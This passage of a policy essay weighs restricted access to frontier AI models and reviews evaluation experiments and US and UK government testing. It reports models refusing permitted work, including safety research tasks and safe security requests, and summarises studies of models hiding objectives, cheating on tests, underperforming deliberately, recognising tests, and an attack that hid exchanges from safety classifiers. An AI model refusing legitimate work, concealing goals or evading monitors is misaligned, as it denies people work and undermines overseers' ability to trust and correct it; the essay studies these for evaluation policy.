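Restriction could also help by making developers less afraid of evaluators. If the safeguards against leaks work, a developer can safely show more, and evaluators who see more make fewer mistakes. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false negatives and also false positives, in which a tester overestimates a model's dangerous abilities. A false positive can harm innovation by keeping a harmless model off the market.

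Even if better security lets developers safely show evaluators more, they may choose not to, because it removes a reason for refusing without giving them a reason to agree. A developer that expects an awkward finding, or wants to launch next week, has reason to refuse even with a secure enclave. UK AISI's deep access in 2025 did not get it access to Mythos 5.1. Charnock and colleagues note that companies volunteer for outside tests, and infer that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. That inference is weaker for access that companies don't already grant.

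Most buyers can't judge a frontier model for themselves, so a cautious hospital or defence agency may adopt one sooner if a competent body has tested it, and people there will find uses for it that the developer never considered. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that a certificate offers "at most a false sense of security". His reason is that a drug has fixed chemistry and measurable risks, whereas a language model can meet an almost unlimited range of inputs. This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe in general, but it has much less force against a narrow statement, such as that testers could not get the model to complete a network intrusion in 200 attempts with its safeguards off.

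Even a sound narrow result reassures only buyers who can read it, and the American benchmark is classified. It is also unclear whether doubts about the model are holding buyers back. Ee and Kraprayoon think a regulated hospital mainly needs people who can supervise a new tool and fit it into daily work without disrupting the wards, and a test report doesn't supply those people.

### Fewer users, fewer lines of work

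The oldest argument against restriction comes from the economics of invention. Economists once studied each invention separately, asking how large a reward would make someone produce it. Scotchmer (1991), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, pointed out that most inventors build on earlier inventions, so protecting the first inventor also affects later ones.

Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, turned this into a model with two properties. Innovation is sequential when each invention builds on the last, as Excel built on Lotus 1-2-3 and Lotus on VisiCalc. It is complementary when different firms try different approaches, so that a second firm raises the chance that somebody succeeds. If one firm succeeds with probability $p_1$ and at least one of two succeeds with probability $p_2$, then

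$$p_1 < p_2 < 2p_1$$

Suppose one firm's chance of success, $p_1$, is 30% and a second firm has the same, independent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds, $p_2$, is then 51%, or 1.7 times as high. If the goal takes three steps, each building on the last, with one attempt per firm at each, a lone firm reaches it 2.7% of the time. Two firms that share what they learn reach it 13.3% of the time, nearly five times as often. Excluding one of the two firms therefore reduces the chance of success by a larger proportion when the goal takes more steps. The exclusion has no effect if the second firm would have tried the same thing as the first.

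Bessen and Maskin argue that the owner of the first invention may block worthwhile follow-on work, even though the owner could charge for the use of the invention, because the owner doesn't know how much that work is worth. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) gives a simple version of this problem that is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose a follow-on project costs $6 million and is worth either $10 million or $7 million, and only the follow-on inventor knows which. The owner can charge $4 million, which the inventor can afford only if the project is worth $10 million, or $1 million, which the inventor can afford in either case. If the owner thinks the two values are equally likely, the higher fee earns more on average, so the owner charges it and a $7 million project doesn't happen, even though it is worth more than it costs.

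In the same model, follow-on work can also be more likely when someone owns the first invention. Without an owner, two rivals may each hold back for fear of spending money and losing to the other. With these numbers, if the better project has a 50% chance, follow-on work happens about 72% of the time without an owner and 50% with one. But if the better project has only a 20% chance, the owner charges the low fee and the work always happens, compared with about 58% of the time without an owner. Galasso and Schankerman conclude from the theoretical literature that "anything can happen". In their own evidence, from court decisions on patents, blocking occurs mainly where large owners face small follow-on firms.

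A frontier developer and its applicants are in roughly that position. Anthropic selects partners by vetting instead of price, but it still has to guess what each applicant would do with access, which is hardest for early-stage research. Murray, Aghion and colleagues argue in *Of Mice and Academics* (2008) that openness matters most when nobody can list an idea's applications in advance, because it lets newcomers in cheaply and some of them start entirely new lines of research. A programme that asks applicants for a specific security use, as Liu's proposed criteria would, screens out people who don't yet know what they will find.

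Patents are an imperfect comparison, however, because a patent can last 20 years, while a model restriction may last weeks, during which outsiders keep the previous model. Most of the excluded projects would then be delayed rather than prevented. The theory of cumulative innovation is therefore a strong argument against long or repeated restrictions, but a weaker one against a single short restriction. It also doesn't justify giving everything away, since Bessen and Maskin assume that imitators need time or money to catch up, and the first inventor would otherwise earn nothing.

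### Official discretion and the value of waiting

Companies also decide what to build before they know what officials will allow. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* shows why this uncertainty slows them down. When investors can't recover money once it is spent and expect new information, investing now makes sense only if waiting would cost more than the information is worth. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, even if the average outcome stays the same.

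For example, a startup could spend $10 million building a product on a restricted model. The product will be worth $24 million if access continues and nothing if officials cut off access. If both outcomes are equally likely, investing today gains $2 million on average. Waiting three months for the officials' decision gains $7 million on average, because the startup spends nothing if it loses access. It will therefore wait unless the delay costs more than $5 million. If the product were certain to be worth $12 million, investing today would still gain $2 million, but the startup would have no such reason to wait. For this reason, the economics survey *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* concludes that stable and credible policy may do more for investment than tax incentives.

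Critics have a good case that American policy is that unpredictable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote in July that nobody outside government knew what had made Anthropic's withdrawn models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes requiring approval for AI as is done for drugs, but it calls the current arrangement "somehow worse than a formal licensing process" because a licensing body created by Congress would have to publish reasons and hear appeals. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* also describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

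Discretion also gives officials bargaining power. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that whoever can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, and that the demands tend to grow. Loesel's example is China, which began in 2022 by requiring platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it required security assessments for public generative AI, and regulators later withheld approval until a model's politics satisfied them. One example from a one-party state is weak evidence for a prediction about Washington, but within six weeks of Loesel writing in May, Anthropic was negotiating privately with the White House to get its products back.

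None of this is an argument against restriction itself. A fixed 30-day wait under published rules would give investors almost no reason to delay, and Loesel himself accepts voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before release. Discretion also has advantages. A rigid public threshold encourages developers to train models that fall just below it, and officials who have no flexible power to intervene may overreact after the first serious attack. Published reasons and a deadline would remove much of the uncertainty without making the test itself public.

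### Who can afford the review

Lyons' other objection is that review protects the companies it is supposed to control. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for large and small companies. If a review cost $5 million, that would be half the annual revenue of a $10 million company and 0.05% of the annual revenue of a $10 billion one. Some startups would give up, and the survivors would make their products more alike to pass review. Lyons notes that economists were not very surprised when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023.

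Lyons wrote before the order, about a mandatory scheme for AI models in general. The order's scheme is much narrower, and few of the companies that can train a model it covers are small. The incumbency argument therefore has limited force among model developers for now, but it would become stronger if training costs fell and the threshold did not change.

It applies more directly to the companies that use the models. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), advantage in cybersecurity used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, but now comes partly from access to models, which lets AI developers help decide which defenders get the best tools. The free-market critics disagree about Glasswing. Lyons praises it as the responsible self-policing that makes a government mandate unnecessary, while the R Street Institute cites it as an example of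 large, well-known firms getting in first.

A repair to a widely used operating system or cloud service protects millions of people who never applied for access themselves. This justifies starting with large partners such as Amazon or the Linux Foundation, but not keeping a small rival out after the urgent repairs are finished.

### Secrecy and the errors nobody catches

People who design a test are badly placed to notice its flaws. Outsiders bring other methods, and Charnock and colleagues expect them to expose blind spots and badly set danger thresholds. If outsiders can keep using the same version of a model, they can also repeat a developer's experiment and see whether the published result was merely its best run. Secrecy excludes most of these outsiders and makes exaggeration harder to detect. Ee and Kraprayoon concede that restricted access makes it hard to check whether Mythos is as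 much of an advance as Anthropic claims.

Opening something to inspection doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its faults. Mythos Preview found a bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had sat in public code for 27 years. R Street takes this as a reason to give many more people strong models. It may be one, but it also shows that many potential reviewers can miss the same bug for decades. The number of independent methods probably matters more than the number of people. One possible compromise is therefore to have several outside teams with different approaches test a model under secrecy terms, with the test questions kept unpublished. This would keep much of the error-catching but lose criticism from people nobody thought to invite.

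### A break-even calculation

A simple model puts the head start and the lost use on one scale. Suppose that a restriction lasts $w$ weeks and that a comparable open model, which attackers can use freely, arrives after $L$ weeks. Until then partners fix $d$ flaws a week, each worth $h$ in avoided damage. Everyone else forgoes general use worth $V$ a week for as long as the restriction lasts. The net benefit is

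$$B(w) = h \cdot d \cdot \min(w, L) - V \cdot w$$

With the invented values $d = 50$, $h$ = \$2 million, $V$ = \$60 million and $L = 20$, each week of head start avoids \$100 million of damage and costs \$60 million. A 20-week restriction therefore has a net gain of \$800 million. A 30-week restriction gains only \$200 million, because attackers have an equivalent model for the last ten weeks, so the costs continue but no further damage is avoided. The net gain falls to zero at about 33 weeks.

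In this model, the best policy is either to restrict access exactly until the open model arrives or not to restrict it at all, depending on whether $h \cdot d$ is larger than $V$. Officials have to choose $w$ before they know $L$, and mistakes are expensive. If they plan for 20 weeks and the open model arrives after 12, the \$800 million gain falls to zero.

The model leaves out several things that would change the answer:

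- **Falling returns.** Partners will probably fix the easiest flaws first. If the weekly number starts at 50 and falls by two each week, the best restriction lasts about 10 weeks and gains roughly \$200 million, and a 20-week one gains almost nothing.
- **Leaks.** A leak to every attacker in week 5 would turn the 20-week restriction into a \$700 million loss. A narrower leak, like the one through a contractor in April, would do less damage, but the formula has no place for it.
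- **Slow installation.** A patch shipped a week before attackers catch up protects only the users who have installed it, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. Late fixes are therefore worth less than $h$.
- **Unequal losses.** A positive total can hide a hospital that was attacked while it waited for access, or a startup that closed.
- **Changing costs.** Some forgone use is only postponed, which makes $V$ too high. If inventions build on one another, on the other hand, the weekly loss grows as the restriction goes on.

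Researchers could estimate some of these quantities. Partner programmes can count the flaws they fix, which gives $d$. For $L$, Ee and Kraprayoon put the past lag of open-weight models at about eight months, or 35 weeks, though the lag may be shorter or longer for finding flaws than for general capability. $h$ is harder to estimate because it depends on how likely attackers were to find each flaw on their own, which nobody observes directly. $V$ is harder still because it includes products that no one has thought of yet. One of the few ways to estimate it is to compare firms that suddenly lost access to a model with similar firms that had never relied on it.

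## Experiments on what evaluators miss when access is limited

The argument for giving evaluators deeper access to a model is that they will make fewer mistakes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argued that evaluators who see only outputs will overlook serious faults, and that technical, legal and physical safeguards could protect a developer's secrets during deeper tests. Researchers have since run experiments comparing evaluators with different access to the same models. Access to the internals helped a lot in some experiments and hardly at all in others.

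### Testing a model by changing it

Black-box testers can't try every possible prompt, so the worst answer they find is only a lower bound on how bad the model's answers can be. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether testers get closer to the true worst case by altering the model itself.

The researchers took an open model with 8 billion parameters and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove a body of knowledge from a model. They targeted biology knowledge with dangerous uses and produced 65 versions of the model that had lost it to varying degrees. They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven tests. Five changed only the prompt, while the other six changed the model's internals, in some cases by briefly retraining it.

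The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. The version with the best overall unlearning score got 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The most effective prompt-only test raised this version's score to 28%, so a black-box tester could reasonably have reported that the knowledge was gone. But the most effective test that altered the model's internals raised it to 66%. Across the best versions from all eight methods, the gap between the two kinds of test ranged from 7 to 40 percentage points.

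The stronger of two retraining tests did at least as well as the best prompt-only test on 64 of the 65 versions. Casper had already argued for deeper access, so it helps that the team included a check that most of its members could not influence. Team members from UK AISI ran their own prompt-only tests without telling the others their method, and retraining matched or beat those tests on 60 versions.

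Che and colleagues also tried to predict how each version would fare under the worst prompt-only test, using four tests as predictors. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 if all four were prompt-only and 0.83 if they could include tests that altered the model. This is a modest gain, from about 59% of the variation explained to about 69%.

Retraining directly measures the risk of an open-weight or stolen model, but for a closed model it gives a cautious estimate that will usually be too high, because the model may contain knowledge that no prompt would bring out. It's unclear how far the result extends to other models, because all 65 versions came from the same small one. Retraining was similarly effective on nine ready-made models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them, but nine were too few to show whether results on one kind of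 test predicted results on the other.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores in training by means its developers didn't intend, then trained it to conceal this. Four teams who had not been told the objective searched for it, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the team with only an API failed.

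The experiment had only four teams, so if one was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The experiment also can't separate the effect of access to the parameters from that of access to the training data, because the deeper access included both. A team that came across a revealing document in the training data might not have needed to look inside the model.

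People can play this game only once per model, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They took 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each one in four different ways. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

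With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, a helper model wrote a large and varied set of prompts and the agent read the answers. Tools that read or altered the models' internals did less well. On the easiest group of models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

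The internals often contained useful evidence that the agent failed to use. One model had learned to cheat on programming tests, and a tool correctly pointed the agent to internal activity related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Another tool, which was meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they didn't have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

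This is good evidence against the idea that deeper access always improves an audit, although it doesn't show that public access is enough. The best tools needed more control over the prompt than a chat window allows, so an evaluator would have to ask the developer for that control. A human specialist might have made better use of the model's internals than the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Black-box access has done worse against models that deliberately underperform on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify such models.

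### Which questions need the internals

Goyal and colleagues suggest that these results are mixed because the value of access depends on what the auditor wants to know. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how many layers of the target model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

One task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people. The estimate is an average over the classifier's outputs, so more queries helped and seeing the internals made little difference. Another task was to detect a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Auditors did better when they saw more of the internals, probably because a false answer is easier to invent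 than the activity inside the model that should have produced it.

The last task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The measure was the chance that the auditor would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect:

| What the auditor had | Score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
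| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Access to one internal layer therefore raised the auditors' scores more than 2,900 extra transcripts did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. But the auditors had learned to recognise only one kind of lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds, the average score of auditors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lie more access made them worse. A government that relied on such a detector would want to know which kinds of lie it had been trained on.

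Queries alone can be enough to find flaws when the model is simple. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict outcomes for stroke patients. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Giving it the parameters of two clean networks hardly changed how accurately it described them. However, these models take only 25 clinical variables as input, whereas a language model accepts almost any text, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models. The study's figures on false alarms may be more relevant. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of all the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test, mostly because the irregularity was real but too small to count.

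### Refusals, reasoning text and time

When evaluators can test only the released version of a model, their results partly reflect how often it refuses. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 security tasks, each divided into stages from explaining a flaw to writing a working attack. Five of the seven closed models refused every request that the researchers classed as risky, so an evaluator would have given them a score of zero on those requests regardless of their ability. The three open-weight models rarely refused and succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests that the researchers could check.

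The same five models also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests, so tests of the released version would understate their value to defenders too. Some of the classification is debatable. Three security experts judged how close each demonstration of a flaw would bring someone to a usable attack, and pairs of experts agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82% of the time.

A version with reduced safeguards removes most of this problem, and it probably matters more for larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that the difference in dangerous ability between models with and without safeguards grew with model size in two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It measures this ability indirectly, multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its accuracy on harmless ones. An evaluator needs both versions to tell how much protection the safeguards provide,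 because the helpful-only model shows what could happen if they failed and the released model shows what a user can get while they hold.

A model's written reasoning can help evaluators explain its results. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill or because it declined to help, and its final answer can look the same in both cases. Charnock and colleagues note that the reasoning can help evaluators tell which happened. Reasoning also helps evaluators catch misbehaviour. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) summarises work at OpenAI by Guan and colleagues, who compared monitors across 13 evaluations. Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better in nearly all settings than monitors that had access only to the model's actions.

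*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a possible reason, based on small models that apply the same layers several times. In several examples where a hint in the prompt had influenced the model, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer left it out.

Access to raw reasoning is practical, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided it from their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It is less certain how long this access will stay useful. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for developers and governments, warns that models can recognise a test without writing that down, and argues that outside evaluators therefore need white-box access. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends disclosing how much the reasoning reveals beyond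 the model's actions, and reconsidering the effort to preserve it if that amount shrinks.

The evidence on time is indirect because the experiments varied how much computation models could use, not how many weeks evaluators had. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks, with computing budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual on most of them. Scores kept rising with budget on several benchmarks, and newer models generally gained more. Evaluations with a fixed budget may therefore underestimate the capabilities of each new generation by more than the last.

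The effect is large in cybersecurity. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in its suite of short hacking exercises were solved only when models had a budget of at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the longest tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time would take a human about 2 hours when the models had 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when they had 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at the lower budget would have greatly underestimated the models. In separate tests on simulated networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

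More machines can replace some of the extra weeks by running many attempts at once, but this doesn't speed up a single long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget into several shorter attempts worked least well on tasks where the model has to keep working in one changing environment. Their comparison used software and mathematics, but breaking into a network also requires sustained work in one changing environment. More machines also don't give people the time they need to notice that a test has gone wrong and repair it.

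Extra testing sometimes reveals nothing. On a set of medical questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within the usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, but even a budget of 5 million tokens would have added almost nothing because the model was using its tokens unproductively. Evaluators can therefore learn more by plotting the score against the budget to see whether the score is still rising than by noting that the model ran out of tokens.

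### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how much these differences should matter to an official who receives a clean result, meaning that the test found nothing. Let $p$ be the chance, before testing, that the model has a dangerous ability. The test catches a share $s$ of the models that have it and raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of those that don't. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

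$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and a test wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If the test catches half of the dangerous models, it misses 50 and clears 855 of the 900 harmless ones, so 50 of the 905 clean results, or about 5.5%, are wrong. If it catches 90% of the dangerous models, it misses 10, and about 1.2% of the clean results are wrong.

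| Invented test | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Chance of danger after a clean result | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 50% | 5% | 5.5% | 53% |
| Deep | 90% | 5% | 1.2% | 67% |
| Deep but noisy | 90% | 20% | 1.4% | 33% |

The noisy test is almost as reassuring as the deep one when it finds nothing. But two in three of its alarms are false, so if officials held back every model that set it off, most of those delayed would be harmless. *AuditBench* and the stroke study both suggest this is a realistic danger, so evaluators also need enough time and access to check their own alarms.

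Repeating a shallow test adds almost nothing to the first clean result if every repeat misses the same models. Four clean results from independent shallow tests would reduce the chance that a model is dangerous to about 0.8%, which is better than one deep test, but real tests are rarely independent. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well their eleven tests worked. Testers do better to combine different kinds of test.

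The value of $s$ for the classified American benchmark is not public, and none of these experiments can supply it. Researchers could count the misses because they had planted the flaw or suppressed the knowledge themselves. With a real frontier model, nobody knows the right answer. Government testers may do better than the experiments suggest, since they have specialists, secret questions and often model versions with reduced safeguards. But they may do worse, because current models are far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter one and better at recognising tests. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

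The agencies could estimate $s$ by planting a known ability in a few trial models, mixing these with ordinary ones, and counting how often their own evaluators find it. They could then publish the rate without revealing any test questions. The rate would still be only an estimate, because planted behaviours are an imperfect guide, but it would give buyers and legislators some basis for trusting a clean result.

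### Whether deeper access is worth the security risk

Developers can rightly object that every extra kind of access creates another opportunity for a leak. One way to weigh this risk is to use the invented numbers. Before testing, the chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it is 5% for the shallow test and 1% for the deep test. If a leak would do as much harm as a missed ability, deeper access is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a leak by less than 4 percentage points. If a leak would do ten times as much harm, as the theft of a model's parameters might, the limit drops to 0.4 points. The benefit also depends on somebody acting on what the evaluator finds.

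Structured access, which keeps the parameters on the developer's servers, could supply most of what proved useful in these experiments: one internal layer for the lie detectors, retraining jobs, and control over the prompts for the best *AuditBench* tools. The exception is the helpful-only model, which a dishonest evaluator could misuse through the interface itself, so the developer still depends on vetting and logs. Other industries already manage comparable risks. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms.

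## What government and independent evaluations have shown

Testers have found serious faults in frontier models, and developers have repaired some of them quickly. Nobody can say what share of faults the testers missed, because the total number in a real model is unknown. During 2026, governments and companies withheld more of the evidence that outsiders would need to judge the results.

### Faults that developers repaired

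The best-documented repairs date from 2025, and OpenAI described several in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). Early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, helped CAISI's staff understand its design. They later attacked the released version and found two security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but CAISI's staff then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day.

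To test OpenAI's filters against biological misuse, UK AISI received prototypes of the filters, helpful-only models and the written reasoning of the monitor that decides what to block. It could also switch off individual protections to test the others. The institute filed more than a dozen reports, and some led OpenAI to make engineering changes or retrain its classifiers. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also describes changes at Anthropic, where one attack hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers so well that the company redesigned part of its safeguards instead of fixing a single vulnerability.

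This work continued for months and covered several versions, so developers could fix faults that testers had found in earlier ones. Testers usually have much less time with a finished model. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had less than a week before its launch in September 2025. Anyone who finds a serious fault late in such a short period can report it, but has little chance of checking the fix before release.

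Both accounts come from the companies that made the repairs, and neither states how many findings the company decided not to act on. The repairs are probably real, since a company has little reason to invent a security flaw in its own product, but it is harder to tell how typical they are.

Some evaluation results are useful even though they don't lead to repairs. UK AISI tested whether four frontier models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. It confirmed no instances of sabotage, but found that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused safety-related research tasks, which matters to anyone who plans to use these models for that work.

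Independent evaluators have also led a developer to correct its reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating research, in which it found the company's case inadequate. METR then published an updated review that took account of Anthropic's planned changes to the report, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed, so readers could see what the company's response had changed.

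### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Some of CAISI's public reports covered models it could test without anyone's permission. In the June letter, Senator Budd's office cited two evaluations, published in September 2025 and May 2026, of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Budd argued that CAISI's work on security weaknesses in those models helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

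The second evaluation came out about five weeks before the halt. The Wall Street Journal first reported the halt on 9 June 2026, in Amrith Ramkumar's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to Gizmodo's summary in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new executive order. The directive came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

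Concern about misuse is a good reason to withhold a report that explains how to get past a filter, but a much weaker reason to withhold a comparison of DeepSeek with American models, because anyone can download DeepSeek and run the same tests. CAISI could also publish a result without the method, just as software companies announce a fix before describing the flaw.

The pause had not ended five months later. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. One director had lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Its name had also changed, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's and half the lowest figure in the Federation of American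 Scientists memo for running 15 to 30 evaluations a year.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could be true. There is no published case of altered findings, but outsiders can't compare an agency's findings with what officials say about them if the agency doesn't publish them.

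CAISI also has little legal protection. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law defines its current responsibilities, so more money alone might not give it the authority to do its job. Some of the companies it tests want it strengthened. OpenAI called for this the week before the halt became public, perhaps because one competent tester is easier to deal with than several agencies with overlapping demands. According to the Journal, some officials thought the order was assigning a new group work that CAISI already did.

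### The withheld framework and the lawsuit

The administration was equally secretive about the rules for early access. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in early August that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the voluntary framework it finished in August.

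Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued federal agencies to obtain the testing framework. Hale (2026) covered the suit on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, including the allegation that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption. The group relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. The Act exempts properly classified material and confidential business information, and a framework for secret tests of private companies' models could contain a lot of both.

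The first release came within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described 132 pages on which officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The pages showed that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US Chief Technology Officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. The group and the government reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in early November Cairncross's office declined in a letter to produce key documents despite that agreement.

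Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead counsel, told Marcus that keeping the terms and criteria among a few powerful people was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and led to mistakes that openness could prevent. The released pages don't support the suspicion of corruption, but they are too heavily redacted to rule it out. Even if everyone acts in good faith, a company that can't read the definition of a covered model may submit the wrong model or submit the right one too late.

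The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions and any unfixed flaws the tests reveal. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how long a review takes, who chooses the partners, or how a company can object.

### Britain's access after American tests

UK AISI had access to earlier Mythos models but not to Mythos 5.1 before its launch. A likely reason emerged in late September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

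A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", and described the practice as the policy for every new frontier model. The earlier British access doesn't necessarily contradict this, since American testers may have gone first then too. But British testers would find it difficult to plan around such an informal policy.

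Anthropic appeared to comply. In its announcement of Mythos 5.1, it said that only a set of American organisations had the model, and that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that on 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly counted the Claude launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. There is less evidence about OpenAI's conduct, because the reports describe what officials asked it to do but not what it did.

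The security argument makes most sense for a restricted model with strong hacking abilities. If Mythos 5.1 could find unknown flaws in American government networks, officials would want to repair them before more people had the model, including those in friendly countries. The argument is weaker for a model already on sale, because UK AISI can use the public version like any other customer. The request then mainly deprives it of versions with reduced safeguards and of access before launch, when its findings are most useful to the developer.

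The Americans may also be worse off, since a second team with its own methods can catch faults that the first one missed. British testers can still contribute if they go second and have enough time before the launch. If the launch date is fixed, a 30-day American review may leave no time for British testing.

The administration changed course within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, cited a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again give UK AISI early access without conflict with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when it published the story. If the report is correct, the reversal removed an American objection but gave the institute no right of access to models, and this or a later administration could renew the request.

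### What METR could read and what it could publish

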